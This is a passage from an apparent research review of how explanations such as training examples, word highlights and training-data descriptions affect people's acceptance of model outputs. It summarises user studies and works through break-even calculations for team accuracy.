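Examples might make people more willing to accept whatever the model outputs. This could help when the model is accurate and do harm when it is poor, even if the examples teach people nothing.

Let *p* be the share of the model's outputs that are right, *a* the share of right outputs that a person accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who rejects a wrong output ends up with the right answer. The accuracy of the person and the model together is therefore

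$$\text{team accuracy} \;=\; p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Suppose that without examples people accept 80% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones. With examples, they accept 90% of right outputs and 75% of wrong ones. The results for two models as accurate as those in the pipe experiment would be:

| Accuracy of the model | Team without examples | Team with examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 83.5% | +7.5 points |
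| 55% | 62% | 60.75% | −1.25 points |

The same examples, with the same effect on people, help in one case and hurt in the other. The change in team accuracy is the gain on right outputs minus the loss on wrong ones, *p*Δ*a* − (1 − *p*)Δ*b*, where Δ*a* and Δ*b* are the increases in acceptance. Setting this to zero gives the accuracy at which the examples make no difference:

$$p^{*} \;=\; \frac{\Delta b}{\Delta a + \Delta b} \;=\; \frac{15}{10+15} \;=\; 60\%$$

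The examples raise the team's accuracy when the model's accuracy is above 60% and lower it when the model's accuracy is below that. If the examples increased acceptance of right and wrong outputs by the same amount, the break-even point would be 50%.

These examples do not help people tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists measure this ability with d′, the difference between the two acceptance rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. It is 0.59 without the examples and 0.61 with them, which is practically no change. With the accurate model, the team improves because the person rejects fewer of the model's answers. The person would do even better by accepting every answer, which would match the model's accuracy of 90%.

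Examples that improved people's judgement would produce a different pattern. Suppose they raised acceptance of right outputs from 80% to 85% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 60% to 50%. The team's accuracy would rise from 76% to 81.5% with the better model, and from 62% to 69.25% with the worse one. The gain is larger with the worse model because it makes more mistakes for people to catch. So if attributions improve decisions only when the model is accurate, they are more likely to be persuading people than improving their judgement. The pipe experiment can't settle this, because it did not score decisions.

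The break-even point depends on the task. With more than two possible answers, someone who rejects a wrong output may still choose another wrong answer. If a birdwatcher who rejects a wrong species names the right one only half the time, rejecting mistakes produces half as many correct answers, and the break-even point falls from 60% to about 43%. The same persuasive photographs would then help slightly with a classifier that is right 55% of the time.

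The break-even point can also depend on what each kind of mistake costs. If a manager accepts a false warning, the company pays for a pipe it did not need, and if she rejects a true one, the pipe bursts. Suppose a burst costs three times as much as a needless replacement. The gain on right outputs then counts three times, and the break-even point in money terms is 15 ÷ (3 × 10 + 15), or about 33%.

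The accuracy in the formula is the share of correct outputs among those a person sees, which can also differ from the accuracy people are told. In the pipe experiment, people saw only predictions of failure. Suppose one pipe in ten will fail, and the model correctly classifies 90% of the failing pipes and 90% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 pipes, it flags 90 that will fail and 90 that will not, so half of its warnings are false even though its accuracy is 90%. Examples that persuade a manager to accept more of these warnings would lower the accuracy of her decisions, even if they saved the company money.

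### Do explanations persuade people to accept mistakes?

The acceptance rates in that calculation are invented. Some measured rates come from experiments that varied the model's accuracy and recorded what participants did, but the participants saw feature attributions instead of training examples.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to act as a social media administrator and decide whether tweets were offensive. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then the same 15 again with a classifier's output beside them. Depending on the group, the classifier was right on 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets, and its output had highlights on the words that had driven its decision ("faithful" highlights), highlights on random words, or no highlights. The analysis covered 286 people, about 32 for each of the nine combinations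 of accuracy and highlighting.

The table shows the average trust rating and how often people changed a label to match the classifier, as a share of their chances to do so:

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Trust rating | Changed a wrong label to the classifier's right one | Changed a right label to the classifier's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
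| | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
| | Random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |
| | None | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |

Accuracy affected the trust ratings more than the explanations did. Highlights never raised trust, and random highlights lowered it for the classifier that was 76% accurate. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that the explanation raised trust in the accurate model.

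With the 97%-accurate classifier, people who saw faithful highlights switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one far more often than people who saw no highlights, even though their trust ratings were slightly lower. With the less accurate classifiers, the highlights made almost no difference to how often people did this. Perhaps people who rarely see the classifier make an error stop looking for errors, and the highlights then give them a reason to accept the wrong answer.

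The 36% and 6% figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 97% classifier made so few mistakes that each person had only about one chance to follow a wrong prediction. The difference is roughly eleven people versus two. It was statistically significant, but Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of their behavioural measure ambiguous and want further tests of it.

At face value, the faithful highlights raised the rate of good changes by 6 points and bad ones by 30. By the break-even formula, the highlights would have helped only if the classifier was right in more than 83% (30 ÷ 36) of the cases where it disagreed with the person. This is much stricter than being right on 83% of all tweets, because people and a good classifier agree on most of the easy ones.

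Ratings of understanding can poorly reflect what a person could learn from a model. Papenmeier and colleagues made the classifier with 3% accuracy by training the 97% classifier on reversed labels, so it nearly always gives the opposite of the correct answer. Someone who noticed this could reverse its answers and be right 97% of the time. Yet participants rated it as less predictable than the accurate classifier and felt they understood it less. Ratings of understanding may partly measure whether the reader agrees with the output.

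*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether explanations work differently for right and wrong outputs. In the study, 218 people saw the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, each with a suitability score from a system. Three scores were accurate, according to ratings from an earlier group of organisational psychology students, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score. Everyone then gave their own score from 0 to 100.

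When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well, which was meant to help participants. In one case, the chart showed an applicant's English lowering her score although her CV described it as fluent, so a participant who compared the two could have seen that something was wrong.

People noticed bad scores to some extent, moving an average of about 27 points away from the inaccurate scores and 15 from the accurate ones. But those who saw the bars stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not, while the bars made no significant difference for the accurate ones. The bars also made people feel they understood the system better, without changing how much they said they trusted it. Hunsicker and colleagues note that *It's Complicated*, a 2022 article by Papenmeier and colleagues, is further evidence that people's trust can differ from their behaviour.

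Unlike Zhou and colleagues with the pipes, the researchers tested this interaction. They found it in an exploratory analysis, after their planned analysis showed no effect of the kind they expected. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but the statistic it gives, F(1, 216) = 7.40, corresponds to about 0.007. The evidence is still reasonably strong, though weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The experiment covered only large errors that always went in the same direction.

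Hunsicker and colleagues warn that example-based explanations might work differently from the bars. If influential training examples did have the same effect, they would bring people closer to the model's answer when it was wrong and change nothing when it was right. A more accurate model would make the harm rarer, but the examples would break even only at 100% accuracy and would never help.

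## Do training examples improve people's judgement?

The experiments on highlights and bar charts do not show whether training examples would also lead people to accept mistakes. Researchers have tested whether examples help people predict what a model will do, notice its errors and make better decisions with it. Examples have helped most when people could judge one output by comparing it with similar cases. They have helped little when people tried to predict a model's behaviour or find a hidden fault in it. Most of these experiments used nearest-neighbour examples or examples the researchers wrote, so the results may not apply to influential examples.

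### Predicting the model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on a new case. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this ability in 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The study used two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

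In a "forward" test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. In a "counterfactual" test, they saw a case and the model's output and predicted its output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was right on half the cases, and half the edits changed its output, so students could not do well just by giving the correct answer.

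One of the five kinds of explanation was a "prototype", a stored case that a modified version of the network treated as most similar to the one in question. Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 63% (p = 0.032). In the forward tests, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. The gain in the counterfactual tests is uncertain because it was the only significant result among ten (five kinds of explanation in two tests). If no explanation had any effect, ten independent results would include at least one p-value that low about 28% of the time.

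In one counterfactual test, the original review said that a film was mostly bad but had a funny moment or two, and the model called it positive. The prototype was another lukewarm review built around the word "but". The edited review kept that structure, and the model still called it positive. Students got three of six answers right before seeing either the prototype or a list of word weights, and five of six afterwards. For another review, the prototype had no important words marked, and Hase and Bansal themselves could not see why the model had matched it to the review.

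Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found no improvement in prediction. They invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal, and asked 45 healthy adults to imagine being the patient. One group saw rules, such as a temperature above which the advice would change. Another saw a similar past situation in which the same advice had proved correct, and a different one in which the opposite advice had proved correct. The third saw no explanation.

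After 18 practice cases, everyone tried to predict the system's advice in 30 new situations and name the factor that had decided it. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice. Rules helped people name the deciding factor, but examples did not. The task may have been too easy to show much benefit, since people without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. How well people thought they understood the system did not correlate with how well they predicted it.

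Researchers have also used language models instead of people in tests of this kind. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can do the task without using the explanation, so their scores may be weak evidence of whether it would help a person.

### Spotting a wrong label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared nearest neighbours with heat maps in a larger experiment. They showed 320 members of the public photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether each label was right. About half the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of objects and animals, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Some saw only the photograph, label and confidence score. Others also saw either a heat map or the three training photographs of the predicted class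 that were closest to the photograph being judged in the classifier's internal representation.

A third of the labels were right and a third were ordinary mistakes. The remaining third were wrong because the researchers had altered the photographs, almost invisibly, to fool the classifier. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
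|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and a heat map (three kinds) | 72.1–73.9% | 56.7–61.7% |
| Confidence and three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown heat maps, for two of the three kinds of heat map. They also did better than people shown only the confidence score, but the paper does not list that difference as significant. On dogs, they did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score.

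The neighbours helped when they made a mismatch visible. In one case the classifier labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet, and even the closest lorikeets in the training set had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Dog breeds are harder to tell apart. The neighbours were often dogs that looked almost identical to the one in the photograph, which encouraged people to accept the wrong label.

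The result for dogs reverses when the answers are weighted to match unaltered photographs, most of which the classifier labels correctly. People shown neighbours then judged 82.9% of labels correctly, more than any other group. A rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence would get 81.1%. The reversal is probably partly because neighbours made people more willing to accept labels in general. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, raising acceptance of both right and wrong labels by 10 percentage points would lower accuracy by 3.3 points if a third of the labels were right and raise it by 6 points if 80% were.

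Before each question, every group also saw three random training photographs of the predicted class, so the experiment measured what people gain from similar examples beyond what they learn from random ones. It may understate the value of showing examples at all.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, used the same kind of example throughout and varied how well people knew the subject. They asked 96 native English speakers to judge a neural network's labels for handwritten digits. Half the digits were ordinary Arabic numerals and half were in Kannada, a script from Karnataka, India. Each label came with three nearest neighbours as examples. Nine of the 21 labels in each script were wrong.

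People recognised 77% of the mistakes on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada digits. They recognised almost all the correct labels on familiar digits and 90% on Kannada digits. The published totals for correct labels are slightly smaller than the number of answers collected, so the percentages seem to leave out answers at the middle of the five-point scale. The same people judged both scripts, so differences between people can't explain the gap.

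Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people catch the Kannada mistakes, but every participant saw examples, so there is no comparison group. The experiment does show that people can see similar cases and still miss most mistakes in an unfamiliar subject. Even so, participants rated the examples shown with Kannada mistakes 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly higher than those shown with mistakes on familiar digits.

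### Finding a hidden fault

A developer also needs to notice when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. The model may rely on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a model that estimates a child's stage of development from hand X-rays might use a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people notice such faults. They made models rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background by adding it to the training images of one class. In their user study, 200 people assessed dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. One group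 knew that the models might rely on spurious signals, and the other did not. The table shows the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Training examples ranked by influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

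Concept scores measure how much an output depends on a feature the user names, such as the tag. Only people who saw these scores and also received a warning rejected the faulty model.

The median rating with influential examples was 3 in every case. People who saw the examples without a warning rated both the faulty model and the sound model lower than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made them more cautious in general without helping them find the fault, although medians on a five-point scale can hide small differences.

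The automated tests by Adebayo and colleagues suggest a reason. When the model was faulty and the test image contained the planted signal, such as a tag on an X-ray, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. But a developer who doesn't suspect the fault has no reason to choose a tagged X-ray, and the training images listed for an ordinary X-ray didn't reliably reveal the fault. When the model was faulty, more of the top-ranked images also belonged to the same class as the test image, so a faulty model could produce a more convincing list.

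The influence scores came from a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network, and the two models' outputs correlated at 0.87. Participants therefore saw real influence scores for the linear model rather than for the network they were judging.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations can expose unknown spurious signals. But its evidence is an automated measure, and a person may not notice a difference that a program can detect.

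*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants knew they were looking for a fault. The researchers trained classifiers on film reviews in which certain neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns appeared mainly in positive reviews. Nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing each did three tasks, with a different kind of explanation and a different type of planted word each time. In each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews and tried to identify the planted words. They could also type in new text to see how the model responded.

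| Explanation | Planted words found | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Plain influential examples were almost useless, and the students mostly gave up on them early. Reviews could be long, and the students had to work out which word made each one influential. The explanation that worked best highlighted those words. With only nine students, it is uncertain whether this worked better than ordinary highlights, but plain examples did far worse than either. Outliers probably don't explain the poor result, because the researchers used the relative influence scores of Barshan and colleagues, which give outliers less weight.

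*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used influence scores to find wrong labels in the data that teaches a chatbot what people prefer. People found more wrong labels in 100 samples chosen by influence than in 100 random samples, which supports using the scores to decide what to check first. But the experiment compared two sets of data, not people working with and without an explanation. The paper also tried using influence scores to bring a non-expert's labels closer to an expert's, but it simulated both labellers.

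Debugging studies often use this shortcut of simulating the person who checks the examples. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) describes experiments that used the true labels of suspicious training examples as if a person had supplied them. The graduate students gave up early, which a simulated checker would not have done.

### Making better decisions

In a second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, 45 other people chose the insulin dose themselves. The system's advice was right two-thirds of the time, and participants had 18 practice cases with feedback to learn when it failed. Its mistakes came from slightly wrong thresholds. For instance, it advised a lower dose if someone planned more than 20 minutes of exercise, but the correct threshold was 17 minutes.

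People who saw examples followed the system's advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. They also made the most correct decisions, but the differences between the groups were small and not significant (p = 0.19). Following the advice more often could produce a small improvement even if the examples didn't help people judge it, because the system was right twice as often as it was wrong.

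The examples may also have been unusually persuasive, because participants could see from each one that the same advice had worked before. An influential example has a label but no record of the advice having worked.

The results were better in an experiment on mushroom picking, where accepting a wrong label can be fatal. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) compared heat maps, nearest neighbours, and descriptions of the visual concepts that parts of the network respond to. A different group of participants, representing ordinary users, saw each kind. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most overall, but the effects varied between mushrooms. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong label or trust a right one.

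*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) also found evidence in favour of examples. Across two prediction tasks, people with example-based explanations made more accurate decisions than the AI did alone, but people with feature attributions did not. Examples led people to rely more on the AI when it was right, without making them less accurate when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people with feature attributions were less accurate than people with no AI at all.

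One would expect this pattern if examples improve people's judgement and do not merely persuade them. But the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a planned test.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what people had to do with the examples. A mushroom picker can compare one mushroom with a few photographs. In the insulin task, people had to infer a threshold from pairs of cases, and in the film-review task they had to find a word that many long texts shared. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when they appear beside the case being judged. Their forward test did not show the two together, and some students said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

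How well people know the subject also matters. People did better with neighbours on everyday objects than on dog breeds, and better on familiar digits than on Kannada ones. Someone who doesn't know how much a Kannada digit can vary can see that two shapes differ, but can't tell whether they are different digits. A birdwatcher shown three photographs of gulls might see that a tern has been wrongly labelled a gull, while a beginner might not notice the difference.

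There is little sign that expertise in machine learning helps people use training examples to judge a model's labels. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated their ImageNet test with 11 researchers in the field. The six who saw nearest-neighbour examples judged 76.7% of labels correctly, almost the same as the public's 76.1%. The five who saw heat maps scored 68.0%. Even if all 330 answers were independent, a gap that large between the two groups would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

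Neighbours also helped ordinary users with mushrooms, so subject knowledge does not explain everything. Some mistakes may be visible to anyone who has a good comparison, which would fit the large variation between individual mushrooms.

The role of time is less clear. Van der Waa and colleagues think a longer practice period might have helped people who saw examples, since it takes time to infer a boundary from single cases. But extra time does not help someone who cannot see what is wrong. In Ford and Keane's experiment, people spent about 15 seconds on each mistake in both scripts, yet they caught far fewer of the mistakes in Kannada. The students who looked for planted words also spent about as long with plain influential examples as with highlights, and found much less.

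### Do the findings apply to influential examples?

The best evidence of a benefit comes from experiments that showed people nearest neighbours. The two experiments above that gave people influential examples to find hidden faults had poor results, but the type of example may not explain this, because the tasks were also harder. None of the experiments described here showed some people nearest neighbours and others influential examples for the same task.

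The findings plausibly transfer, because both methods usually produce a row of labelled training examples, and a reader who doesn't know how a tool chose them can respond only to the examples and their labels. If she decides that a bird is a gull after seeing three photographs of gulls, she should decide the same whichever method found them.

Nearest neighbours and influential examples may also have similar effects on the model. For each of 500 test cases, *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) removed up to 20 nearest neighbours from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. Removing influential examples instead changed the loss and the predictions by similar amounts. However, to save computation, the paper searched only 1,000 training examples for influential ones, so it may have missed the most influential. The paper says the comparison needs more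 work.

Findings about nearest neighbours may not transfer to influential examples, because the two sets of examples often differ. Influential examples can be outliers, as the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the experimenters deliberately gave some training images wrong labels, then listed the ten most helpful and ten most harmful images for a handwritten 9 that the model had misread. All ten helpful images were correctly labelled 9s, much like a list of nearest neighbours, while all ten harmful ones had wrong labels.

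A developer would find the second list very useful, but someone who only wants to know what the digit is could find it baffling. The results were less clear for chest X-rays, where the experimenters had mislabelled only three of the ten most harmful images. Others had odd patterns or artefacts, and a reader without medical training might not know what to make of them.

Sindlinger and colleagues found that how relevant a language model's influential examples are, and in what way, also varies with the model's size. The results of a user study with one model might therefore not hold for another.

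An automated test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggests that the choice of method can affect which clues are available to users. They studied a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another and tends to predict that it does when the two share words. For each wrong prediction, they checked whether the most important word in the chosen training example appeared in both of its sentences, which would help expose this tendency. Depending on how they scored the words' importance, it did in 72% or 81% of cases when they chose examples by similarity, and in 38% or 40% when they chose them by influence.

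Dissimilar examples also remove the cue that made nearest neighbours useful for catching errors. If even the nearest lorikeets look unlike the bird in the photograph, the label is probably wrong, but an influential lorikeet may look unlike the bird even when the label is right. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and the nearest neighbours look clearly different from the new photograph for 60% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. When the neighbours look different, the label then has a 60% chance of being wrong. If influential examples look different for 60% of wrong labels and 50% of right ones, that chance is only 23%, barely more than the 20% for any label.

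Influential examples are therefore more likely to share the persuasive effect of nearest neighbours than their benefit. They could reassure people just as much if they happen to look like the case in question, but if they look different, that would be a poor reason to reject the label. For an end-user deciding whether to accept one output, the evidence favours showing similar cases. Influential examples are better suited to developers looking for faulty data, and the film-review experiment suggests that developers also need to see which part of each example mattered.

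## Do descriptions of the whole training set help?

Unlike three photographs of similar gulls, a description of the whole training set can show a birdwatcher how many gulls and terns the classifier learned from, who labelled them, and how many of the labels are wrong. Developers already write such descriptions for each other in "datasheets", a standard format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 for recording where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is for. Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt of the University of Manitoba adapted the format for end-users, and their experiments provide much of the evidence on how people respond to them.

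### Trust when the data look flawed

*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) presents two studies. In the first, Anik and Bunt interviewed 17 people, only two of them experts in machine learning, about an early set of questions and answers describing training data. All 17 wanted to know more about training data, and 16 thought the descriptions could affect their trust. One expert worried that a list of known problems would make people complain about a dataset even if the system was fair. Anik and Bunt kept the list and added detail to almost all the answers. They dropped the questions about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset, which participants had found less useful.

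The final version answered questions in five categories: data collection, the demographics of the people covered, recommended uses, potential problems, and general information. In the second study, 27 people with varying knowledge of machine learning used these descriptions to judge four imaginary systems. Two made recommendations with serious consequences, one on bail and the other on university admission. Of the other two, one recognised facial expressions and the other identified people by their voices. The data for bail and facial expressions had visible flaws, such as small samples, uneven demographics and known errors, while the data for admissions and voices were fairly balanced.

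Participants rated the systems with flawed data lower than the others on both trust (median 26.5 versus 31, on a scale from 6 to 42) and fairness (median 17.5 versus 22.5, on a scale from 4 to 28), with p < 0.001 for each. They found the descriptions equally informative in both cases, with a median of 6 out of 7. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly from beginners'.

Trust fell when the data looked worse, as it should. But the bail and facial-expression systems always had the flawed data, so people who already disliked those uses of AI could have given the same ratings without reading the descriptions. Varying which systems had flawed data would have separated the two explanations. The study also had no group that saw no descriptions. It measured trust but not reliance, because participants never had to accept or reject an output. Most participants were young graduates, and the University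 of Manitoba's publication list for the project, *Data-Centric Explanations*, includes a 2024 paper on the difficulty of recruiting a more diverse group.

The interviews are better evidence that people responded to the content of the descriptions. Of the 27 participants, 22 said that specific details affected their trust. The other five said they trusted the systems more just because a description existed. This is worrying because a company could gain such people's trust by publishing almost any description.

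Eighteen participants named the demographics as the most influential part of the descriptions. One imagined being a rejected applicant from India who found that only 1% of the training data came from Indians and suspected that the model had not learned enough about people like them. Most participants (21) said the descriptions helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. The other six wanted more information, and three of these, all experts, wanted to know how the system reached its decisions. Almost all participants found the descriptions easy to understand, though four of the nine experts thought they would be better suited to people with a background in machine learning.

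Everyone wanted descriptions for systems that make important decisions. For things like advertisements and video recommendations, 22 saw no need for them.

### Finding faults in a system

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system. Some read a description of its training data written as a story, and others read one in question-and-answer form. The format affected what people criticised, how accurate their criticisms were, and how useful they found the description.

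*Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), a summary by one of the researchers, describes some of these differences but gives no figures. People who read the story connected several problems and considered the system as a whole. Those who used the question-and-answer version made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but they missed problems they had not thought to ask about. Influential examples had a similar weakness in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, where a developer who did not suspect hospital tags had no reason to examine a tagged X-ray. Both groups in the hiring study had a description, so we can't tell how many faults people would have found without one.

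Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether people notice unfairness that comes from biased data. They trained a simple model to predict which defendants would reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida, that have a known racial bias. They trained a second model on a version of the records that they had altered to reduce this bias. Each of 160 crowdworkers judged six predictions from one of the models and rated their fairness from 1 to 7. Depending on the group, the explanation showed one of the following:

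- how much weight the model gave to each feature, such as race, age and past convictions
- what percentage of the people in each category, such as each race or age group, had reoffended in the training data
- which changes to the defendant's record would have changed the prediction
- how many people in the training data had exactly the same record, and what percentage of them had reoffended

People rated the model trained on the raw records as less fair (p = 0.03), so they noticed the bias to some extent. They also gave lower ratings when changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction (p < 0.001). The third kind of explanation exposed these cases most clearly because it stated that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. This advantage was statistically significant only after controlling for people's views on using race at all. A third of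 participants considered using race fair or were neutral, and this group did not rate the biased model lower.

Participants also explained their ratings in writing. Only a few questioned the training data, and almost all of them had seen the percentages for each group or the identical records. One suspected that more African Americans stayed out of trouble than the records showed. The percentages could prompt that suspicion, but they weren't enough to confirm it or rule it out, because a high figure might reflect either people's behaviour or how the police and courts recorded it.

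The explanations with identical records received the lowest fairness ratings, although the difference was not quite significant. People objected that there were too few matching records or that these barely supported the prediction. They had reason to object, because for 16% of the test data, most people with the same record had done the opposite of what the model predicted.

In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, by contrast, similar training examples made people more willing to accept wrong labels. Those examples all came from the breed the classifier had named, whereas Dodge and colleagues also counted matching cases with the opposite outcome. Including such cases may be a simple way to make examples less persuasive when the model is wrong.

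### Observed and possible harms

A longer description gives readers more to check, but it may also impress them more. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 people judged AI systems using summary or detailed descriptions of the training data. Some versions hid part of the text until the reader asked for it. The detailed descriptions increased perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and people preferred them even though they took more mental effort. Hiding text did not reliably reduce this effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

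Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, consider what harms these favourable ratings might hide. The detailed descriptions did take extra effort, but effort averaged only 3.5 out of 7, and Anik and Bunt do not count it as a clear harm. People also read some parts of the detailed descriptions and overlooked others, and the summaries sometimes left people uncertain.

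Researchers have proposed more serious harms but have not yet shown that they occur. People may overestimate how well they understand the system, notice mainly what confirms their first impression, and then rely on the system too much. *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2023) suggested studying such effects, but the 2026 experiment could not detect over-reliance because nobody had to make a consequential decision. It did measure understanding by the accuracy of people's criticisms, which Anik and Bunt call a limited measure because participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information.

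There is more direct evidence of harm from explanations that include training examples. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether extra material could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. Each of the 83 participants saw one of three explanations, the fullest of which added charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. The paper concludes that such material can win unjustified support for a discriminatory model. Because the charts and profiles were added together, the study can't show which was responsible. The profiles also described only the candidate's nearest neighbours, so the result is a reason to be careful with descriptions of a whole dataset but doesn't prove that they mislead people.

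Anik and Bunt suggest a warning label, which might state that a description can help people assess what the data cover and lack but cannot verify that any single prediction is correct or fair. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that disclosing limits may not be enough, because no label can list everything an explanation leaves out, and readers must understand the warning and know how to act on it. The doctor in the 2023 interviews had little time even for the explanation and might not read a label.

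### Improving a model by changing its data

In a 2021 workshop paper, *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, Anik and Bunt called for objective measures and for research that combines dataset descriptions with explanations of how a system decides. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) did both. In the study, 70 health workers and trainees who had cared for diabetes patients tried to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The model was trained on the records of 768 women and had an initial accuracy of 80%. The records contained many implausible zeros and extreme values.

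Each participant used one of three dashboards. The first described the data, with the distribution of each variable, a list of unusual values and an overall quality score. The second described the model, with its main decision rules and the importance of each variable. The third combined the two. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy. They could remove variables or exclude patients by hand, or choose from a set of automatic corrections. The system then retrained the model.

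| Dashboard | Participants who raised accuracy | Manual attempts that raised accuracy | Automatic attempts that raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 59% | 64% | 43% |
| Model | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 89% | 75% | 59% |

People with the combined dashboard achieved significantly higher model accuracy than those with the data dashboard (p = 0.004) or the model dashboard (p = 0.001). The data dashboard did not significantly outperform the model dashboard (p = 0.10). The combined dashboard also took the most effort. Trust, perceived understanding and scores on a test of understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

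Interviews with 30 other health workers suggest why information about the data was useful. Sixteen said that explanations of the model were not enough to act on by themselves. They already had views about which variables matter in diabetes, and a list of important variables did not show them what to fix. Unusual values gave them something to investigate. One participant reasoned that the many zeros might reflect a fault in the system rather than the patients' condition.

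The advantage of the combined dashboard may be smaller than it looks. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the survey or the task. Only 18 remained in the combined group, compared with 25 and 27 in the others. If the original groups were equal in size, the combined group lost about 13 people and the other two together lost about nine. Perhaps the fuller dashboard overwhelmed some participants, and the more capable ones stayed. If everyone excluded had failed to raise the accuracy, the success rates would be about 52% for the combined dashboard, 52% for the data dashboard and 33% for the model dashboard.

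(The published percentages fit whole numbers of people only if the sizes of the data and model groups are swapped, and this calculation assumes that they are.)

Participants could also try many changes and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the test data, so some of the improvements may be due to luck. Any increase in accuracy counted as a success, and if the test data contained a fifth of the patients, two more correct predictions would raise accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. A fairer test would check the final model on patients whose results the participants had not used to choose their changes.

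### A medical model trained on few older patients

Bhattacharya and colleagues mention excluding patients over 80 from the training data as one possible change, which could raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse for older people. None of the experiments above compared a dataset description with influential examples on the same task, but this imagined case shows what each could reveal.

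Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from 10,000 patients to detect a heart condition, and only 100 of those patients are over 80. The model then wrongly classifies an 84-year-old woman as healthy.

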